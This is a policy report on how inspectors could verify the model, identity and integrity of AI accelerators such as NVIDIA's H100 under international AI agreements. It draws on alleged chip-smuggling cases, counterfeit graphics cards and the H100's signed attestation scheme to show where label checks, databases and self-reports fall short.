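# Authenticating the Identity and Type of AI Accelerators During Inspections

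## What an inspector has to establish about a chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The H100, which the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a well-known example. Frontier AI development uses thousands of these chips, so several proposals for international agreements on AI would have states declare their accelerators and admit inspectors to the data centers that house them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would have inspectors assess a data center's size and check that it complies with any agreement on hardware. Both tasks go wrong if the installed chips differ from those declared.

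Authenticating a chip means establishing that it is what its owner claims. This is difficult because the host, the party that owns or operates the site, controls nearly everything the inspector can see. The host wrote the declaration, installed the servers, and runs the software that displays the chip's model name. The inspecting side, meaning the inspectors and the laboratories behind them, needs evidence that the host could not have arranged. The host may also be very capable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a hypothetical state with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating verification.

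### What sits in the tray

A data center server slides into its rack like a drawer. An inspector who opens one full of H100s sees mostly metal, because a heat sink or liquid-cooled plate covers every accelerator. Under each cover, the accelerator's parts sit one inside another.

The innermost part is the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA (2022). The die shares a sealed package with its memory, which in the H100 consists of five stacks of memory chips totalling 80 gigabytes. The package sits on a circuit board, and the two together make up the module. NVIDIA sells the H100 mainly in two board forms. SXM5 is a flat module that fastens to a larger board inside the server, and PCIe is a card that plugs into a slot like a graphics card. A server typically holds four or eight modules.

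An ordinary inventory lists the serial numbers of the server and the module, which the maker prints on labels. The package has markings on its surface, but any identifier unique to the die is stored electronically and cannot be read by eye. An agreement would regulate the computation that the die performs, while the number on the inspector's list usually belongs to the board around it. A correct board number is evidence about the die only if nobody has replaced the chips on the board.

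### Type, identity and integrity

The question "Is this chip genuine?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Type is which model the chip is, identity is which individual unit it is, and integrity is whether it has remained unmodified since some known state, such as when it left the factory.

Take a declaration with this entry: tray 12, H100 SXM5, 80 gigabytes, serial number ending in 0417, firmware as shipped. (Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls it.)

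- *Type fails.* Unit 0417 is in its slot and nobody has touched it since the factory, but it is an H200, a stronger model that the host entered as an H100.
- *Identity fails.* The slot holds an unmodified H100, but a different one. Unit 0417 has gone to a site that the host never declared, and an unregistered chip fills the gap.
- *Integrity fails.* Unit 0417 is in its slot and is an H100, but someone has replaced its firmware, and it no longer keeps a log that the agreement requires.

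Which of these failures matters most depends on the agreement. Swapping one H100 for another is tolerable under an agreement that caps total computing power, as long as nobody is using the missing unit elsewhere, but not under one that tracks every chip from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart consider tampering checks relevant only where chips carry mechanisms that someone could tamper with. That seems slightly too narrow, since an inspector who relies on anything a chip reports about itself also needs to know that nobody has altered the chip to misreport.

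*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses "integrity" in a wider sense, in which a chip has integrity if it has the hardware features it is supposed to have. This requires a proper design as well as the absence of tampering. A chip that left the factory with a hidden flaw and has not been modified since would pass the narrower test but fail Baker's. Built-in flaws are much harder to test for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists scanning a chip's physical layout and checking whether it matches the design files as an open research problem. The discussion below uses the narrower sense, so a finding of integrity is only as reliable as the known state against which the chip is compared.

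### One die, several models

For many accelerators, an expert cannot tell the model by taking off the cooling plate and looking at the silicon, because the maker sells one die design under several names. NVIDIA's H100, H200 and H20 are a good example. NVIDIA has since moved on to newer generations, but these three are well documented and differ in ways that would matter to an agreement. The H20 is the version NVIDIA made for China under American export limits.

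NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*, a table in its technical documentation, lists the same die, GH100, for all three. The full design has 144 computing units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, but the SXM5 version of the H100 has only 132 enabled and the PCIe version 114. One reason is that dies this large often have manufacturing defects, and a maker can discard fewer of them by selling some with units switched off. According to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a vendor's guide, dies that cannot run 132 units reliably can still ship as PCIe cards. Even genuine cards of the same model can differ inside, because NVIDIA's description of the PCIe version allows either seven or eight of the larger clusters that contain the units.

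Comparing speeds takes some care because published figures can include a shortcut that skips certain zeros. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet gives the SXM5 version 1,979 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) with this shortcut, in the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that AI models use heavily. Without it, the speed is half as high, about 990. NVIDIA's specifications for the H200 give the same 1,979. The figures for the H20 come from the trade press. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives 148 TFLOPS and adds that NVIDIA never disclosed how many units are enabled; the count of 78 is inferred from an entry in a public benchmark database. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) says the H100 is 6.68 times faster, which agrees with 990 divided by 148.

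| Model | Die | Units enabled, of 144 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit matrix arithmetic, without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM5 | GH100 | 132 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about 990 TFLOPS |
| H100 PCIe | GH100 | 114 | 80 GB | 2 TB/s | about 757 TFLOPS |
| H200 SXM | GH100 | no figure given | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about 990 TFLOPS |
| H20 | GH100 | 78 (inferred) | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 148 TFLOPS |

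The H100 SXM5 and the H200 do arithmetic at the same speed but differ in their memory, so a test of arithmetic alone could not distinguish them. If the figure of 78 units is right, the H20 has 59 percent of the H100's units but only 15 percent of its matrix speed, so something besides the number of units must be limiting its matrix arithmetic. Its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is much less reduced, at 44 TFLOPS against the H200's 67, or about two thirds. According to Wccftech's figures, the H20 has 60 megabytes of on-chip cache, the full amount in the GH100 design, while the H100 has 50, so the H20 is not simply an H100 with more switched off.

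A maker can restrict a finished die permanently by blowing fuses, which are tiny one-time links in the silicon. Or it can set the limit in firmware, where the limit holds only as long as the firmware's protection does. The same methods work on the connections between chips, and the H800, an earlier model for China, differed from the H100 mainly in having slower ones. The H20's published specifications don't show which method sets which limit. Where firmware sets the limit, an inspector can be no more certain of a chip's type than of its firmware's integrity.

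The model name also leaves out much of what an inspector needs to check. NVIDIA's list of boards supported by its virtual machine software includes the H100 in SXM5 form with 64, 80 or 94 gigabytes of memory and as a PCIe card with 80 or 94. It also includes several versions of the H800, and an H20 in the same SXM5 form as the H100. A useful declaration of an H100 would therefore also state the board form, memory size and number of enabled units.

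### Two opposite lies

A host who misdeclares chips can do it in either direction.

The host can overstate the computing power at a declared site. For example, it could declare a thousand H100s but move them to a secret site and use them there, out of inspectors' reach. It could then fill the empty slots with weaker working chips or with dummies, which are non-working replicas. Dummy servers have already appeared in an export-control case.

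The host can also declare strong chips as weak ones. Suppose an agreement limits the computing power of a site, and a hall contains a thousand H200s that the host has declared as H20s. The hall's declared capacity would be 148,000 TFLOPS, but its actual capacity would be about 990,000. Understatement may also remove a site from monitoring altogether. Scher and Thiergart expect a regime to define certain chips as "AI chips" and exclude the rest, as American export controls do, and a host would then gain by declaring its chips as an excluded type.

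A check that works against one of the two lies may be useless against the other, because they require different evidence. To rule out overstatement, the inspector needs proof that the chip has the claimed capability. A demonstration can provide this because no host can make a slow chip run faster than its hardware allows. To rule out understatement, the inspector needs proof that the chip lacks a capability, and a demonstration is weak evidence of that because anyone can make a fast chip run slowly.

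Whether a chip counts as "strong" or "weak" also depends on what the agreement measures. The H20 is far slower than the H100 at matrix arithmetic, which dominates training, but it moves data to and from memory about a fifth faster, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished language model generates text. SemiAnalysis put one of NVIDIA's new chips for China, evidently the H20, more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 at running language models. Passing off an H20 as an H100 therefore overstates a site's training capacity and may understate its capacity to serve users.

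### What the verification literature asks of inspectors

Baker gives the most concrete procedure, in an appendix on how states might verify accounts of AI chips under a hypothetical agreement, which is explicitly not a policy suggestion. States would notify an international body of the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from a site's list, and the operator would give them access to those chips. They would check that each reported chip is present in a "diversion detection inspection", and that nobody has tampered with it in a "tampering detection inspection". Video surveillance and human sources would supplement the inspections.

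Random sampling is what makes the workload bearable. If a fraction *f* of the chips is bad and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one chip in twenty is a substitute, examining 45 chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding one, whether the site holds ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Baker applies the same reasoning to the whole world, assuming a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion relevant chips and a serious violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. Baker roughly estimates that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, checks 140,000 items and 25,000 seals a year, so the burden is large but not unheard of.

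All of this assumes that an inspector who examines a bad chip will recognise it. If the check missed bad chips at random half the time, inspectors would need 91 examinations instead of 45, which is tolerable. But misses are unlikely to be random. A host that wants to replace five hundred chips will probably use the same kind of substitute for all of them, and a substitute that passes the check once will tend to pass it every time. In that case, examining more chips would not help. Baker considers the combined inspections capable of detecting an attempted violation with at least 90 percent probability. That seems fair for the sampling but premature for the check, because the appendix does not specify how inspectors would recognise tampering, and Baker's own summary lists methods for verifying hardware among what states still have to develop.

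The procedure depends just as much on the identifiers. The inspector names a number and the host produces a chip, so if the number is only a label, the inspector learns only that the host owns a chip with that label. Scher and Thiergart write that "Basic serial numbers are not adversarially robust." They want each chip to carry a unique identifier, perhaps secured as a secret key inside the chip or as a physical fingerprint, a measurable pattern that manufacturing variation leaves in each unit. A secret key also allows attestation, in which the device signs a report about itself.

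Scher and Thiergart rate chip identity verification as highly feasible and estimate that it would take one to three years to design and implement. By "high" feasibility they mean that they know of no major technological hurdle. Their estimates also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. They note that many AI chips already have some version of the identifier this requires, but that nobody knows how well it would withstand a determined adversary, so states might have to modify existing chips or build new ones. They say new chips would take more than a year to replace a large share of those in use. Until then, inspectors would be working with chips like the H100. It contains a private key, but Scher and Thiergart think it is unclear how well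 that key is secured, and they suspect that existing chips would not hold out against the most capable states.

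## Labels, serial numbers and paperwork

The simplest way to check a declared chip is to read the number printed on it. A server has a serial number on its shipping box and on its chassis (its metal case), and each accelerator module inside has its own. An inspector compares these numbers with the host's declaration and with the maker's sales record, which lists the serial numbers of the units it shipped and who bought them. NVIDIA often sells modules to a server company, which installs them and sells the finished machine, so the inspecting side may need records from both firms to trace a module to its host.

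Comparing the makers' sales records with the host's declaration can reveal discrepancies before inspectors travel. If the makers shipped 1,000 modules to a host that has declared 900, the host has to account for the other 100. An inspector who works only from the declaration on site would miss them. But a sales record shows only the first buyer, who may since have resold the chips, and it won't reveal chips that the host bought through somebody else.

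An inspector on site can read the serial number on a box label in seconds. The inspector has to unpack the server or find it in its rack to read the chassis number, and someone usually has to shut the server down and open it to read the module numbers. With thousands of servers to check, inspectors will be tempted to stop at the box or the chassis.

When the numbers agree, the inspector knows only that a label with the right number is present. This is evidence of type and identity only if the label is still on the object the maker attached it to and that object still contains its original parts. The host has had custody of the label and the object since delivery, and so has had the opportunity to move the label or replace parts. A match is not evidence of integrity, because someone can replace a chip's firmware without touching the label.

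A label check is still worth doing because it catches honest mistakes, such as a technician swapping a module during a repair without updating the records. It also makes deception harder work, since a host that has moved 2,000 servers elsewhere must put 2,000 labelled objects in their place. American prosecutors allege that a group of smugglers did this.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer is an American company that builds servers around NVIDIA's accelerators. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company, which is not a defendant. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior executive; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

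Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty, Gerut reported in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest* (2026). Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express. Liaw maintains his plea of not guilty, and Chang is at large.

Reports differ on some of the dates. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors and lists Liaw's trial as upcoming on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published on 1 December 2026, dates the plea agreement to 12 November and Liaw's next court appearance to 3 May 2027. The EconoTimes date for Liaw is probably more reliable because that report is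 later. Both reports give 8 September 2027 for Sun's sentencing.

The following account is the prosecutors' allegation. A guilty plea admits the offences charged, but not necessarily every detail in an indictment, and Sun's plea proves nothing against Liaw or Chang. Most of the account comes from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the charges.

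Between 2024 and 2025, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro, supposedly for its own use. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, names the company as OBON, of Bangkok. Company-1 had a shipping firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them on to China, which American law did not allow without a licence. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

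The sales records did not prevent this. They correctly named Company-1 as the buyer, but a sales record does not show where the goods are a month later. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives supplied false documents as evidence that the servers would stay with Company-1. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment, reports that these included false leases, which made it look as though Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

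As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and started audits. Three inspections each failed in a different way.

The first was an audit by the company in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to carry it out (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*).

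The company planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. By then the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of dummies. Sun expected the staging to need about 100 people, along with forklift operators and a shuttle bus to the hotel. The Super Micro auditor was allegedly off site, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun instead supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers, according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster.

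The often-repeated figure of 2,107 servers comes from this audit. EconoTimes attributes the count to Super Micro's compliance team. Gerut, who follows the indictment more closely, traces it to a text message in which Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. If Gerut is right, the published figure came from one of the people staging the servers, though it may also have been the compliance team's official count.

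The Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, carried out the third inspection. In December 2025 it sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the August dummies by unboxing them, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking them in Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes dates a recording of this work to 18 December, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly met the officer under the name "Michael" and answered questions as a representative of Company-1's law firm.

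Surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling, and prosecutors published images from the footage and quoted messages between the defendants. The Justice Department's announcement does not explain what first alerted investigators, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone caught the substitution by reading a label. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, Super Micro's chief executive wrote that the scheme had deceived both federal authorities and the company's compliance team (Liang, 2026), though he has an obvious interest in presenting the company as a victim. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) also thought the compliance team had apparently missed it.

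The first two inspections mainly show what happens when the inspected party can influence who inspects, or whether anyone inspects at all. One auditor never entered the warehouse, so better labels would not have helped. The December visit is better evidence about labels, because an outside official came in person and the defendants allegedly prepared by changing serial numbers. They evidently expected the officer to check little besides those numbers. However, the announcement says only that they attempted to pass the inspection, and Liang's remark about federal authorities is the closest thing to a public statement that they succeeded.

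The company's suspicion began with its order book, because Company-1 was buying a large number of servers that would need space and power. According to Engadget, officials say that NVIDIA should have noticed that OBON lacked the data center capacity for its purchases, which they put at 100 megawatts. NVIDIA disputes this and says that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. Both positions are reasonable for an exporter deciding whether to ship, since a growing firm may buy servers before its building is ready. An inspector who arrives months later can be stricter, because by then the servers should be running somewhere. Electricity bills and grid connections are harder to fake than leases because other parties hold copies of the records.

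### Hiding a real chip

Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation that prosecutors in Houston announced in December 2025, involved labels that allegedly made accelerators look like something else. This is the reverse of the Super Micro case, in which labels allegedly made worthless objects look like accelerators.

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling, though only part of the case rests on that admission. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and that his shipping papers for one consignment described them as "Computer Servers". According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the prosecutor told reporters that other false descriptions included adapter modules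 and adapter cards.

Prosecutors charged a different man, Fanyue Gong, with hiring workers to replace NVIDIA's labels on chips with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. An undercover agent watched workers do this at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Prosecutors accused a third man, Benlin Yuan, of helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal that the chips were bound for China. Presumably the buyers wanted the chips inspected before accepting them because the false labels gave no assurance of what the chips were.

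Gong's alleged method would help a host understate its computing power. If an agreement covers NVIDIA's H100 and exempts minor brands, a host could relabel its H100s as an exempt brand and leave them off its declaration, without forging any declared serial number. Baker's procedure would never select these chips, because inspectors pick identifiers at random from the site's list. Inspectors therefore also need to choose some items by position, such as the fourth tray in rack 30, and check what is there whether or not the host has declared it.

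The maker's sales records help somewhat more in this situation. They would still show that NVIDIA's modules went to the host or one of its suppliers, and the host would have to explain where the modules are now. The host might say they were resold and produce matching paperwork, so the records give inspectors a reason to investigate further but are not enough to support a finding.

### Weighing, opening and switching on

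An inspector who checks more than the label has three simple ways to expose a non-working replica of a server.

Weight is the quickest of these properties to check, and the inspector doesn't have to open the box. A server full of accelerators is heavy because it has large heat sinks and several power supplies, and all units of one configuration should weigh nearly the same. An empty or crude replica will probably be too light. But weight is also the easiest of these properties to imitate, so a correct weight is only weak evidence that the server is genuine.

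Opening the chassis is more informative because the inspector can see whether the modules, memory and cabling are there and read the numbers on the modules. The Justice Department's description does not make clear how detailed the alleged replicas were inside, so it is uncertain whether they would have passed this check. A convincing interior costs more to build than a convincing exterior, and much more when someone needs thousands of them. But the inspector would mostly see cooling plates, and there might be nothing genuine underneath.

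Switching the server on is the best of the three, because a non-working replica would fail this test. The inspector should see the machine start up and run a short program that uses every accelerator, not just see lights and fans come on. A storage warehouse may not have the necessary power supply, and a liquid-cooled server also needs a cooling circuit, so the inspecting side might have to take selected servers to a place where they can run. Alternatively, the agreement could specify that a server does not count as verified while it is still in its box.

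The inspector would need to test very few machines. According to the Justice Department, the servers that the August audit was meant to find had already gone to China. If all 2,107 units were replicas, switching on any one would have exposed the scheme. A host that keeps some real servers on site is only slightly harder to catch. EconoTimes reports that in a related case in Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China. If someone had replaced those 74 with replicas, an inspector who switched on three of the 130 at random would have had a 92 percent chance of finding at least one replica. Even if only a tenth of a large stock were replicas, 22 tests would give a 90 percent chance. Sampling works only if the inspector chooses the units and keeps them in sight from selection to test.

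None of the three checks would expose a working relabelled part. An H20 that a host presents as an H100 comes in the same board form, sits under a similar cooling plate and starts up normally. Any difference in weight would probably be too small to notice in a complete server. The checks would also miss an H100 under an invented brand name, because switching it on shows only that it works. To identify the model, an inspector has to query the chip electronically, measure how fast it runs, or examine the silicon.

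Replicas are therefore a threat mainly when inspectors don't switch servers on. The alleged staging in Southeast Asia took thousands of dummies and a large crew, but inspectors could have exposed it by plugging one in. A state that expects this check will use working substitutes instead. These cost far more than replicas, so even simple checks make cheating more expensive, though the extra cost will matter less to a government than to a smuggler.

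### Labels that are harder to move

If a label can be transferred with a hair dryer, an obvious remedy is to use one that tears or reveals a hidden pattern when someone peels it off. Manufacturers already sell such labels. An accelerator maker could also engrave the serial number into the chassis or the module's board.

How much this would have helped in the Super Micro case depends on where the labels came from, and the accounts differ. Engadget and Tom's Hardware report that the conspirators took them from genuine servers and put them on the dummies. The Justice Department mentions labels being removed from and attached to the boxes and dummies, but does not say that any came from a real server. It says the real servers had already left for China when cameras recorded the work in December. The labels could have been removed earlier, taken from other boxes, or newly printed. Some of the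 dummies had also been displayed in August, so the brokers may have been giving them new numbers to match the servers the Commerce Department had asked about.

A label that resists peeling would stop someone from moving it off a genuine server, but not from printing a new one. To prevent counterfeits as well, the label needs a feature that is hard to copy, like those on banknotes, and inspectors need a way to check it. The supply of genuine blank labels also needs protection, including from insiders, since two of the three defendants held senior posts at the company whose labels were at issue.

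Even a label that nobody can move or copy identifies only the chassis or board it is attached to, not the components inside or mounted on it. Labels also get damaged in ordinary use, because technicians open servers and replace failed parts, and inspectors would have to decide whether each damaged label was worn or tampered with. The many accelerators already in data centers have ordinary labels. Inspectors could add better ones during a first visit, but these can show only what has happened since then.

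Inspectors could get some of the benefit more cheaply by photographing and marking each object they examine. If an independent inspector had marked the alleged August dummies, the same objects could not easily have been reused in December under new numbers. Seals do this more securely, but they belong with the physical examination of the hardware.

### Databases that flag duplicates

The other common proposal is a database in which each serial number may appear only once. If two sites report the same number, at least one of them has a false label or a false declaration, and inspectors know which sites to check.

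Commercial service contracts can provide a similar check. A Department of Justice indictment over counterfeit network equipment described how the American manufacturer Cisco sold service cover for individual devices. Every genuine device had a unique serial number, and once a customer had bought cover for one number, other devices with that number did not qualify. A buyer who tried to register a counterfeit could therefore discover that its number was already taken. Cisco could detect the duplicate without examining the device, but only if both owners sought cover.

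That condition is the method's weakness. In the Super Micro case, the real servers were allegedly in China, with buyers who had good reason to hide them. If the dummies carried those servers' serial numbers, each number would have appeared in the database only once, at the warehouse where the sales records suggested it would be. The inspector would have found no duplicates and might have taken that as confirmation that the dummies were the real servers.

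The maker would discover a duplicate if a diverted server's number reached it another way, such as through a repair request or a software licence. This probably catches careless owners, but a state running a secret site can do its own repairs and keep its servers off the internet.

The database is more useful against a host that shows the same labels at several declared sites. Inspectors could visit two sites on the same day, or record every number they see and compare the lists afterwards. The database would also expose a forger who copies one genuine number onto many parts, and inspectors could use it to reject numbers that no maker issued. To get around these checks, a host needs a different genuine number for each substitute, and none of them can be in use elsewhere. A host that has diverted real servers has these numbers, because each missing server leaves one free.

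The inspecting side also has to trust the firm that runs the database. Chang and Liaw allegedly worked from inside Super Micro to lift shipment holds and steer audits, so an inspector cannot assume that a maker's records are independent of the people who want to deceive the inspector. The problem is greater between states, because a Chinese inspector at an American data center might reasonably doubt records that NVIDIA, an American company, had supplied under American law. One solution is for makers to deposit their lists with an international body when they ship the chips, before anyone knows which chips an inspector will select. This would prevent a maker from adjusting its records to suit a particular inspection, though the maker could still leave some chips off the list from the start.

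In July 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reported that NVIDIA was making its checks on AI servers stricter in response to the smuggling cases. Stricter sales checks would give inspectors more reliable lists to work from, but inspectors would still need a number from the chip itself to tell whether the object in the rack is the one on the list.

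## What a chip reports about itself

An inspector can use the server to read identifying information from the chip itself rather than from its label. On a machine with NVIDIA accelerators, one command lists each accelerator's model name, serial number, memory size and firmware version. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board for monitoring and restarting the machine remotely, which usually provides a similar list. The inspector can get these identity readouts in seconds without opening the tray.

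They are also unsigned, so the text the inspector sees on screen is only as reliable as everything that handled it on the way there.

### From the chip to the screen

A readout starts with values stored in the module. Some are permanently set in fuses on the die. Others are in a rewritable memory chip on the board, which also holds the part of the firmware that NVIDIA calls the VBIOS. When the server starts, the accelerator presents a device code, a short number that stands for its model. The driver, the program that lets the operating system use the accelerator, reads this code and the other values and passes them to a monitoring tool, which prints them. The management controller gets its values over separate wiring and displays them through its own firmware.

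The host can interfere at each of these stages. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) examines the H100's security against an adversary who runs the server's operating system and boot firmware. This adversary can also rewrite the VBIOS, work through the management controller, and detach or remove accelerators. The adversary in the paper is a dishonest cloud provider, but a host under inspection has the same powers because it administers its own machines. It can show a false name by changing the program that prints the name, without exploiting any flaw in the chip.

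Checking the driver's list against the management controller's adds little, because the same host controls both. An inspector could start the server from their own disk, so that the host no longer controlled the driver and the monitoring tool, but the host would still control the firmware on the module and the main board.

### Graphics cards with false names

Sellers of consumer graphics cards have exploited unsigned readouts for years. In October 2018 TechPowerUp, a hardware website, added a check for fake NVIDIA cards to GPU-Z, its free tool for identifying graphics hardware. The change list, reproduced by Gizmodo Australia, includes 14 old chip designs that were sold under newer names. gHacks' *Latest GPU-Z detects some fake NVIDIA cards* gives the example of a buyer who pays for a GeForce GTX 1060 and receives a much slower GTS 450. The scammers had altered the card's firmware so that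 it reported the better model. In this report's terms, these were relabelled parts with the false label in software. According to Tom's Hardware's *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards*, the updated tool puts "FAKE" in front of the card's name.

GPU-Z checks for mismatched values. W1zzard, an administrator of TechPowerUp's forum, told one user that their card reported the device code of a GF116 chip, but the actual chip was a GF106. A mismatch doesn't always mean fraud. Another user's card had the code of one chip and the circuits of another, with 24 cores instead of the specified 16. W1zzard wasn't sure it was fake, because the card was better than its name suggested and might have been a legitimate rebrand.

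An inspector could use the same comparison as an easy first screen. But the people who ran GPU-Z ran it on their own computers, so only the card was suspect. In a data center, the host supplies both the card and the computer, so it can make all the values agree.

### How an H100 signs a report

Attestation lets an inspector check that a chip's report is unaltered without having to trust the software that relays it. If the chip signs its report with a secret key that nobody else has, the host's software can block or delay the report but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

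NVIDIA introduced this feature with the H100 generation, as part of a system designed to protect cloud customers' data from the company that runs the servers. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the system works. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

The scheme uses pairs of keys. The private key is kept secret and used to make signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The H100 comes with a certificate chain of five certificates. Each one below the top is signed with the private key that matches the public key in the certificate above it.

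| Certificate | Whose key it contains | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's master key | the driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |
| Model | an intermediate key, apparently for one chip model | the driver |
| Provisioner | the key that signs the identities of individual chips | the driver |
| Device identity | this chip's device key | the chip |
| Attestation | the key that signs this chip's reports | the chip |

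The "verifier" in the table is the program that checks the report. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a malicious driver could otherwise supply an entirely false certificate chain, including the root. An attestation goes as follows.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret number that is unique to the chip, the device key, into fuses on the die. Only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
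2. When the chip starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It also computes a measurement of the firmware, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit. It combines this with the device secret to produce the attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different key.
3. The inspector sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip has to include it in the report, so a recording of an earlier report is useless.
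4. The chip returns a report with 64 records, each containing the measurement of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The report also identifies the firmware and driver versions. The chip signs all of this with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the certificates from the bottom of the chain to the top and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then checks the signature and the nonce.
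6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the reported versions, checks the signature on those too, and compares them with the records in the report. Any mismatch means that the chip isn't in an approved state.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the verifier's results, which include the hardware model, an identifier for the unit, the firmware and driver versions, and whether the nonce matched. The results also show whether the signature checks at start-up were on, and whether anyone had enabled the debugging functions that engineers use to look inside a running chip.

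In the set-up that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier runs in a protected area of the server's main processor, and the accelerator runs in a confidential mode. This mode takes effect only after a reset, so an inspector who follows this procedure has to interrupt whatever the accelerator is computing. The protected area matters less to an inspector than to a cloud customer, because anyone can copy the signed report out of the server and check it on another computer.

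### What the signature settles

This check is most useful for establishing *identity*. A correct answer to a fresh nonce shows that the unit's own key was used at that moment, which no label or readout can show. The inspector still needs to know which key belongs to which entry in the declaration, because the declaration lists a printed serial number, such as the one ending in 0417, while the chip presents a key and an electronic identifier. NVIDIA's production records could link them. Alternatively, inspectors could record the serial number and the key together on their first visit and check against that list on later visits.

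The evidence about a chip's *type* is less complete. The chain shows that NVIDIA made the chip, which rules out another maker's part, and an old chip under a new name would have no suitable key. But the report may not distinguish an H100 from an H200 or an H20, which all use the GH100 die. NVIDIA describes the model entry only as "GPU Hardware Model", which could mean the die or the product. A separate check confirms that the chip belongs to one of two generations, but all three products belong to the same one. The firmware version would probably narrow down the product, but it would be safer to look up the unit's identifier in NVIDIA's records and see which product the company sold it as. The inspecting side could also attest a reference sample of each product, a unit it already accepts as genuine, and see whether the reports differ.

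For *integrity*, matching measurements show that the chip was running NVIDIA-approved firmware with approved settings at the time of the report. They don't show what it was running in the months before, or that its circuits are unaltered.

A mismatch is weaker evidence of tampering than it looks, because accelerators of the H100's generation can repair faults in their memory, and a repair changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change, so a chip that has repaired itself can fail attestation even though nobody has tampered with it. Some of these failures are likely in a hall with thousands of accelerators. An inspector should repeat the test with a newer driver before alleging tampering.

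The warning also shows that the records cover some of the hardware configuration as well as the firmware. But it isn't obvious from outside what each record covers. A developer asked about this on NVIDIA's forum, in a question titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and inspectors would need an answer too. Gu and colleagues found that the driver package contains some of the accelerator's firmware, which is probably part of the answer.

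Attestation also covers only the chips that the host connects. An undeclared accelerator in a locked room produces no report, so inspectors still have to search the site.

### The master key

Whoever controls NVIDIA's master key can make any device look genuine. The holder could certify a key stored in an ordinary computer, and that computer could then sign reports for an H100 that doesn't exist.

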